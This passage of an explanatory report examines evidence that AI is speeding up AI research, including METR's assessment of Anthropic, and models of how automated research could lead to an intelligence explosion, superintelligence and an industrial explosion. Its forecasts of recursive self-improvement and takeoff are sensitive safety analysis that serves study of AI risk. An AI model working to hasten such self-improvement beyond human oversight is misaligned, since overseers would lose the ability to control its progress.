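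researcher uplift = *M*^*β*

With *β* at one half and *M* at 8, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

He then varied the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace other work. At zero, code and other work are needed in a fixed ratio, and at high values, more code can make up for less thinking.

| Elasticity | Coding uplift needed to explain the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
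|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. If extra code is of limited use, people shift their time to other work, so AI must have made coding extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If extra code is very useful, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speedup is enough to produce the same amount. The effects cancel almost exactly partly by luck, because they offset each other best when output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

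The result is more sensitive to how much of their time people spent coding before AI. Kwa assumed half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and said a fuller analysis should vary it. In the simple model, the uplift would be 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%. The uplift exceeds 2 only if people spent more than a third of their time coding.

The quality of the code is also in doubt. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines per task, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, its real output has grown 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

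People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page showing the dependencies between a project's tasks. A reader of Kwa's post described something similar at work, where a team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch from human to AI style can't explain the later growth. His central estimate of an uplift of about 2.5 seems reasonable for coding help alone, but quality and time use are uncertain enough that the true figure could be below 2.

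To get from people to research as a whole, Kwa used a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt:

research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. Anthropic said in April that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress. By this rule, that statement is consistent with Kwa's estimate but not with the fourfold uplift its staff reported, which would have made research 2.1 times as fast. Greenblatt thought at the time that a true fourfold uplift was very unlikely.

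### Tasks that agents finish alone

A company could also count how many research tasks its AI agents complete without human help. To work out the speedup from this success rate, it must account for the time people spend describing each task, checking the result and redoing the failures. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and describing and checking it takes half an hour. If the agents succeed half the time, a person who redoes every failure spends on average 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 hours per task, a speedup of 1.5. If the agents succeed a quarter of the time, the speedup is only 1.09. Below a success rate of one in six, handing over the task takes more time than it saves.

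Staff would also choose which tasks to hand over. If they handed over only tasks that suit the agents, the success rate would overstate how much of all research the agents could do. If success encouraged staff to hand over harder tasks, the rate could stay flat while the agents improved. Outsiders would need to see the tasks to tell which was happening.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on AI progress itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also held about 15 interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is a non-profit funded by donations and takes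 no payment for such work. Anthropic did, however, give METR free use of its models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. Their estimate was far above the 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had expected for the year, and it led several forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier.

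The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026) lists the estimates of how much faster the score has risen since October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

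The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark questions is distributed, and METR said most of these fitted the data about equally well. So the low end of 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, is a serious possibility if the index is the only evidence.

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores less trustworthy than Anthropic's. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

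Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He says that with public models alone, one could argue that the large Mythos model had caused a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. METR judged a lasting change more plausible after including the newer internal models.

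To test this, dprkay (2026), an outsider, redrew the published graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. Distinguishing a jump from a steeper slope matters when extending the trend, because a jump from one larger model raises the score only once, while a steeper slope adds more every month.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

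Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's help. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best public scores rose 90% faster from April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause, though one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

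METR's figure of 1.9 compares the pace of progress in two periods, while a progress multiplier compares the current pace with what it would be without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.18, and the progress multiplier would be 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The multiplier would be higher if progress would have slowed without AI, for example because researchers had already made the easier discoveries.

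Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from doubled progress to the labour uplift it would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. If training compute and better algorithms each normally supply half of the growth in effective compute, and only algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. She used a range of two to three times.
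2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup is the square root of the labour uplift, so the uplift must be 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, the required uplift might be about 10.

She noticed that her figure of 10 is close to the 12 from the staff polls. The match is some evidence for her figure, because the polls and the index are separate data. But her figure depends strongly on its assumptions. If the progress multiplier is 1.6 instead of 2, algorithms must improve 2.2 times as fast, and the uplift after the second step is about 5.

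Growth in computing power for experiments could lower the estimate of AI's contribution further. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more experiment compute. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle whether Anthropic did so. By his calculation, counting such a scale-up cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. In Cotra's second step, if experiment compute had also risen to three times its earlier trend, a labour uplift of 3, rather than 9, would be enough to make algorithms improve three times as fast.

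The share of the gain that comes from extra computing power matters for future progress. Chips and money limit the computing power available for experiments, so a speedup that depends on it could fade even if the AI researchers keep getting better. One could still credit AI with the whole gain, since its help made the extra computing power worth buying.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that labour had already roughly doubled the pace of AI research without running short of computing power, which rules out the view that experiments impose a very tight limit. He added that the limit could still slow research later. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew alongside labour, the doubling is much weaker evidence against even a tight limit.

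### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described this evidence as confidential and said it could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

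Outsiders can recalculate the trend from the published index scores, as dprkay did, and can test some of Anthropic's released models. They can't examine the estimates of algorithmic progress, the intermediate measures of research speed, the details of possible bottlenecks or most of METR's reasons for the 80% guess. They are therefore well placed to dispute the 1.9 figure but have to trust METR on much of the rest, including its view that the hidden evidence supports the same conclusion.

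METR was limited to records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that the central estimate is wrong, but it would be valuable for a second group with the same access to check it.

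METR was also able to compare Anthropic's private assessment with what it published. In August the company said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim to investors. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

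The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but 2 is the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

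## From automated research to superintelligence

Anthropic's threshold concerns a doubled pace of progress, whereas a takeoff forecast concerns what happens after AI has taken over the research, including whether the pace keeps rising. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow, because each machine might take longer than its predecessor to design a better one once the easy improvements are gone.

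A software intelligence explosion, on a fixed stock of chips, therefore needs three premises:

1. AI can do AI research, including choosing the experiments.
2. More research labour produces better AI even without more chips.
3. Better AI adds to the research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find.

The first premise is well on the way to being true. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. But GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

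If AI does reach expert level, companies will be able to run many copies of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, with a tenfold uncertainty either way, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes that an expert AI needs no more computing power to run than current models do.

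### When progress speeds itself up

Let *A* be the level of the software, measured by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Let *R* be all the research effort that has ever gone into it, and suppose that

*A* = *R*^*r*

Each doubling of cumulative effort then brings *r* doublings of the software. Economists call *r* the returns to research effort.

Doubling *A* requires *R* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before. After full automation, however, the software supplies the effort, and each doubling also doubles the workforce. The next doubling therefore takes

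2^(1/*r*) / 2

times as long as the last. At *r* = 1 the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. Above 1 the doublings get faster, and below 1 they get slower.

The table shows how long ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) would take if the first took 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use.

| *r* | Effort per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings |
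|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 384 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 28 months |
| 1.9 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 15 months |
| 4 | 1.19 | 0.59 | 11 months |

These figures leave out the jump in pace when AI first takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models that jump as a separate input, along with *r*, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to running more AIs in parallel.

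Chan and colleagues use a fuller version, in which *E* is the research workforce:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* is the return to a larger workforce and *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *E* is proportional to *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so it rises when *λ* exceeds *β*, or equivalently when *r* = *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. With *λ* at 1.40 and *β* at 1.01, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months. AI would then improve as much in about five weeks as it now does in a year.

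That value of *λ* is suspiciously high, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) follows the economist Charles Jones in capping *λ* at 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. With the same *r* but *λ* at 1, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months. So *r* settles whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. (Ord also uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + *λ* − *β*, which has the same threshold of 1 but different values.)

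### Estimates of r

The figures of 1.40 and 1.01 are averages from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared improvements in the efficiency of AI software with the number of people publishing papers in three fields of AI research. Their central estimates of *r* were between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval excludes values below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier estimates that returns may be high enough for an explosion, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

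Other forecasters' estimates of *r* have shifted widely within that range or fallen outside it. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Tom Davidson's best guess fell from 2 in 2022 to 1.2 by 2025. Their own takeoff forecast implied about 4. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI thought that *r* was probably near or below 1 after allowing for data and computing power, and that an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient.

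Much of the disagreement is about what to count as better software. Davidson mainly measured how much less computing power new algorithms need to match an old AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses new abilities. They would also measure how much more computing power the old algorithms would need to match a new AI, which might be enormous. For example, they say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and never play as well as the best chess programs. Davidson doubled his estimate of *r* to allow for this, which they thought was too little. Their argument is reasonable, but it doesn't imply a particular value of *r*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately. In its model, better software gets more research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do.

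Another problem with historical estimates of *r* is that they come from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Some methods work much better at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs and fairly small ones in little runs. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would miss any improvements that larger scale would have unlocked, and *r* would be lower than the historical estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools, and including them would raise *r*.

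All these values of *r* describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They calculated that progress would accelerate without outside help if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents launched, the gain has been about 9% per point, though it has been rising. At 15 points a year, a 9% gain per point makes research 3.6 times as productive each year, less than the factor of 8 needed to reach the threshold.

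The paper came out before Anthropic's October polls, in which staff estimated their uplift at about 12, up from about 4 in the spring. If the index rose 7.5 points in those six months, reported uplift grew by about 16% per point, just over the threshold. If the index rose twice as fast, the figure is under 8%, so the data are too imprecise to settle the question.

### Enough chips for the experiments

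Twenty million AI researchers would have to share a fixed stock of chips for their experiments. Experiments already use most of the supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power. In the baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could occur. The alternative model assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Its elasticity of substitution is about zero, so extra labour achieves little without proportionally more computing power.

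Better algorithms don't lead to an explosion in the second model. If a discovery makes all training ten times more efficient, the company can train a frontier model with ten times the effective compute, but each experiment has to be ten times larger to remain informative about that model. The company can therefore run no more experiments than before. The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments can predict what will work at full size. As Chan and colleagues note, researchers already extrapolate from very small runs, and AI might learn to do it better, but nobody has shown how far such extrapolation can go.

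Kokotajlo and Lifland's main reply is that an AI could choose better experiments. If it learns four times as much from each experiment, research goes four times as fast on the same chips. They make the same argument about the bottleneck formula, which predicts a cap on the speedup if researchers always need the same mix of work. They argue that an AI with excellent research taste could more than double the pace of progress even if coding, half the work, got no faster.

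The forecast therefore depends on how far research taste can improve. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose median answer was that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the best researcher's taste instead of the median researcher's. They guessed from such differences among people that AI could eventually exceed the best human taste at least a thousandfold. A survey of eight people can roughly support the first estimate, but the second extrapolates far beyond the data.

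### From human-only years to months

The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* starts with how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without help from AI or more chips, rather than with a value of *r*. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated this time in years, then divided it by a progress multiplier that rises during the takeoff.

| Step | Human-only years (80% interval) | Multiplier | Calendar time |
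|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 (1.5–10), with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 (2.3–380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to ASI | 95 (2.4–1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The calendar times add up to nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff was about 13, because the lengths are so skewed.

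The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that ten years of research would produce an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and that five more would make it as good as the best. Cumulative research would then have grown by a factor of 1.5. A superintelligent researcher exceeds the best human by twice the margin, on a logarithmic scale, so cumulative research has to grow by 1.5 twice over:

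15 × 1.5² − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the guess for the first jump were ten years instead of five, the same formula would give 20 × 2² − 20 = 60 years for the next step, an increase of 41 years.

The multiplier of 25 is also based on guesses. It starts with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland put their progress at 22% of the thirtyfold speedup, which gives about 7. They based the 22% partly on a poll of six AI safety researchers, then lowered it because frontier research needs more computing power. They raised the 7 to account for the AIs' larger numbers and greater ability, and lowered it for the lack of diversity among identical AIs. A different method, which listed the individual ways AI could help, gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

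To get the calendar time, let *x* be the fraction of the 19 years' research already done. If the multiplier rises exponentially from 25 to 250 as the research proceeds, it equals 25 × 10^*x*, and

time = (19/25) × ∫₀¹ 10^(−*x*) d*x* = (19/25) × 0.9/ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years

or about 3.6 months. The first half of the research takes three-quarters of that time. A multiplier stuck at 25 would have given nine months.

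The result is proportional to the number of human-only years, so it has the same relative uncertainty. The 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 human-only years becomes 13 days to 5.9 years. A forecast of "a few months" is the middle of a range whose upper end is 165 times its lower end.

Even this range is too narrow, because the simulation did not account for uncertainty in the multipliers. One of the survey-based methods gave a 90% interval of 5 to 112 for the superhuman researcher's multiplier. If the multiplier still rose tenfold during the step, 19 human-only years would take 18 months with a starting multiplier of 5 and 24 days with one of 112. FutureSearch's forecasters expected the step to take fewer human-only years (11.5) but more calendar time (about one year). Their medians imply an average speedup of about 11, compared with 63 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

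### Three stages and the time to retrain

At the fast end of that range, an AI would produce a superintelligent successor in 13 days. That is too short to train one from scratch, since a large training run can take three months or more. The AI Futures Project later dealt with this problem in its December 2025 model, which replaced the AI 2027 calculations.

The AI Futures Model follows one company through three stages. The first ends when AI automates coding, a milestone called the Automated Coder. The forecasters estimate the effective compute this requires by extending trends in time horizon, uplift or revenue. The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding helps before a shortage of chips limits experiments, how much research taste the AI has at the start, and how quickly that taste improves. The third stage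 is the intelligence explosion, when people no longer contribute and AI passes the remaining milestones up to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

By the third stage, better coding hardly matters, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments the company can run. The fastest takeoffs usually come from research taste alone. They happen when AI's skill at choosing experiments improves faster than good experiments get harder to find. This is the same comparison that *r* describes, with better judgement in place of a larger workforce. Otherwise, the intelligence explosion peters out, and reaching ASI requires more chips. With Eli Lifland's inputs in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of getting from an Automated Coder to ASI within a year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, largely because the model left out the help AI could give in designing and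 making chips.

Early versions of the model applied each software improvement to the AI immediately. In August 2026 the group added a simulation of the leading AI's training run, so the company has to train an AI with the new methods before it benefits from them. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead also set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for slow steps that nobody had thought of.

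Ord's analysis shows how a minimum generation time, the time from one AI to its improved successor, would limit growth. In a model with *r* above 1, progress reaches infinity at a finite date, much like the superexponential time-horizon curve. But that requires infinitely many generations, each shorter than the last. If each generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each generation brings a larger proportional gain, but it never becomes infinite.

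One of his examples, from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, is an AI that doubles the speed of computers and therefore of its own work. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so computers become infinitely fast after four years. If no doubling could take less than six months, computer speed would instead keep doubling every six months once it reached that limit.

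Ord thinks progress in a plausible intelligence explosion would speed up as AI replaced people, settle into a very fast exponential when the loop of AI improving AI could get no shorter, and then level off near some ceiling. A company might shorten the loop by repeatedly improving the same model instead of training a new one. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that manages its own tools, but Ord expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

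Forecasters disagree widely about how much more efficient AI software can become. Kokotajlo and Lifland contrast an Epoch model called GATE, which by default limits the improvement to a factor of 10,000 (about 13 doublings), with Davidson's earlier model, which allows a factor of a trillion (about 40 doublings). An intelligence explosion could begin in both models but end at very different levels of ability.

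### From AI research to every other kind of thinking

A superintelligent AI researcher could still be mediocre at law or biology, which makes the last step to ASI more difficult. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected most of the researcher's skills to transfer. They treated extending its abilities to all other cognitive tasks as about half as hard as going from a superhuman to a superintelligent researcher.

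A shortage of data is the main reason to doubt this. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have worked around the shortage by using reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. Much of AI research suits this approach, since an AI can change a training method and measure whether the next run goes better. In biology, an AI might have to wait for cells to grow before it could measure a result.

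Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. The narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones didn't. Progress within AI research might also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper would make training 1.8 times cheaper overall, and making it free would only halve the cost. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the other process.

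The AI 2027 interval for this step allows for a stall. Its upper end, a million human-only years, would take nearly 1,700 calendar years even with multipliers of 250 to 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that upper end was probably too high, but considered it conceivable that progress on fixed chips would slow dramatically before ASI.

### Which links the recent evidence strengthens

In November 2026, Davidson said METR's assessment of Anthropic had made him much more confident that AI would soon fully automate AI research, because AI was already better at the work than he had realised and was improving faster. It had made him only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

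He divided the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The strengths of the links multiply, as they do in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, so one weak link can stop progress from accelerating.

Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger, because a moderate rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index brought a large increase in research labour. He thinks the second is only a little stronger, because a shortage of computing power could still slow research later. The doubled pace also doesn't show how much progress depends on methods that work only at ever larger scale, although METR saw no bottlenecks ahead. He thinks the third link is slightly stronger, because some of the recent speedup came from discoveries such as reinforcement learning, which made progress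 easier for a given amount of effort.

Davidson argues that even people who doubt that AI caused the speedup should change their views, because they should then conclude that research effort produces more progress than they thought. That would strengthen the third link instead of the first. But if Anthropic hired faster or gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, total effort grew for reasons outside the loop, and none of the three links need be stronger.

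Davidson is unsure whether there will be an intelligence explosion, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project. He expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerates further, and he doubts that society could handle even that. At a steady threefold speedup, the advance from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, which would take humans alone 19 years, would take more than six years instead of 3.6 months.

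## From superhuman research to broad technological change

Even if a takeoff ended in superintelligence within a year, most of its effects on the world would still lie ahead. Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution requires discoveries in fields other than AI, factories and power stations to put them to use, and people willing to work differently. These take time, though the delays can overlap. Two forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in the same year can therefore disagree by decades about when broad change will happen.

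### Proofs and clinical trials

Some fields need only thought and computation. In mathematics, an AI can write a proof and a computer can check it, so nothing outside the data centre holds up the work. This is one reason some of AI's most striking results in 2026 were mathematical, including the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI disclosed in September. Theoretical computer science, software and much of AI research are similar.

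In medicine, testing can take much longer than design. Moderna fixed the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome became public. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, after eleven months of trials and preparation for manufacture. A superintelligent designer could have saved at most two days of design time. Even these trials were unusually quick, because infections were so common that researchers could tell within months whether the vaccine worked. A trial of a drug meant to improve five-year survival needs at least five years to confirm that it does, unless regulators accept an earlier sign of success.

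Better AI would still speed up medical progress, but only after a delay of several years. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If AI chose candidates well enough to raise the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, but the first of them would arrive no sooner.

Many sciences lie between these extremes. A robotic chemistry laboratory can run experiments all night, but particle physicists and astronomers may wait more than a decade for a new instrument. Simulations can replace some experiments, but researchers still need real measurements to check whether a simulation is accurate.

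Even optimists expect AI to speed up other fields less than AI research itself. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. This tenfold speedup is far below the multipliers of 250 to 2,000 that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for the last step to superintelligence.

### How fast robots could build robots

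Most discoveries have little effect until someone builds something with them. In a 2025 paper for the research group Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson described an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more robot factories. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They estimate that, with current physical technology, the robots and their factories could reproduce themselves about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might do so in days or weeks.

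*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reached a similar figure. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. His model replaced the workers with robots and computer chips and calculated how fast the industries together could grow if they reinvested everything they made. Their output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If the owners reinvested only half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

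Robots themselves add little to the cost. Binder considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock, replacing labour that costs $30 an hour. It would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. Today's economy grows far more slowly because a new factory is useless without people to staff it. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

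The annual doubling would begin only some time after AI could do every job, because the world has few robots and few machines for making them. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Meanwhile, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would get more expensive before they got cheaper.

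Mining natural resources accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen its doubling time to nearly two years.

Chips are a more serious constraint at the start. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so at a human pace the agents would equal roughly 145 to 750 million workers, compared with a world workforce of about 3.5 billion. Efficient open models could raise the number of agents into the billions, if those models were good enough for the work.

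Construction of AI infrastructure has already begun, without robots. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* projects $10.3 trillion of spending on data centres, power systems and chips between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63% of US GDP a year, a larger share than past booms in railways, highways and telecommunications. Some of the chips and power that an automated economy would need may therefore exist before the AI does.

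Binder's calculation depends on AI being able to control robots as well as people control their hands. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job would have this ability, because some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it across the range of factory, mining and repair work. The person who shared a Forethought podcast interview with Binder online thought his work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. That seems right, because the tables give a maximum growth rate, while the actual rate depends on what governments and owners choose to do.

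### The factory and the electric motor

The standard historical case for slow adoption comes from the economic historian Paul David. In his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, he asked why computers had done so little for productivity and compared them with electric motors. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in 1882. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they reached half about two decades later. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

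Electric motors worked, but factories designed for steam power could not make full use of them. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Many owners began by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shaft, which brought only modest savings. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. These changes often required a new factory, so owners whose old factories still ran had good reason to wait.

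In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that AI adoption will take decades regardless of what laboratories achieve, because firms have to reorganise, workers have to learn new roles, and courts and regulators have to decide who is responsible for mistakes. They expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous, as in hospitals. They also discount surveys that seem to show record-breaking adoption, because these count even people who only occasionally ask a chatbot a question.

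Binder replies that a few years of delay matter little compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the delay is only a few years, but in David's case it was forty. Binder's comparison of AI to skilled workers joining a firm is a better argument. Unlike an electric motor, an AI with expert abilities could redesign the factory around itself, write the software and train the staff. New firms could also build their work around AI from the start, as fast-growing industries did with motors.

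These replies are weaker where the delay comes from the law, because an AI that could diagnose patients perfectly would still need permission to treat them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, think regulation is unlikely to prevent very fast growth. They point out that England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers evaded the bans and Parliament had repealed them by the 1840s. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology from others, but weaker evidence about rules on who may practise medicine or law, which have lasted for generations in countries that could have profited from relaxing them.

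### A quarter of American firms

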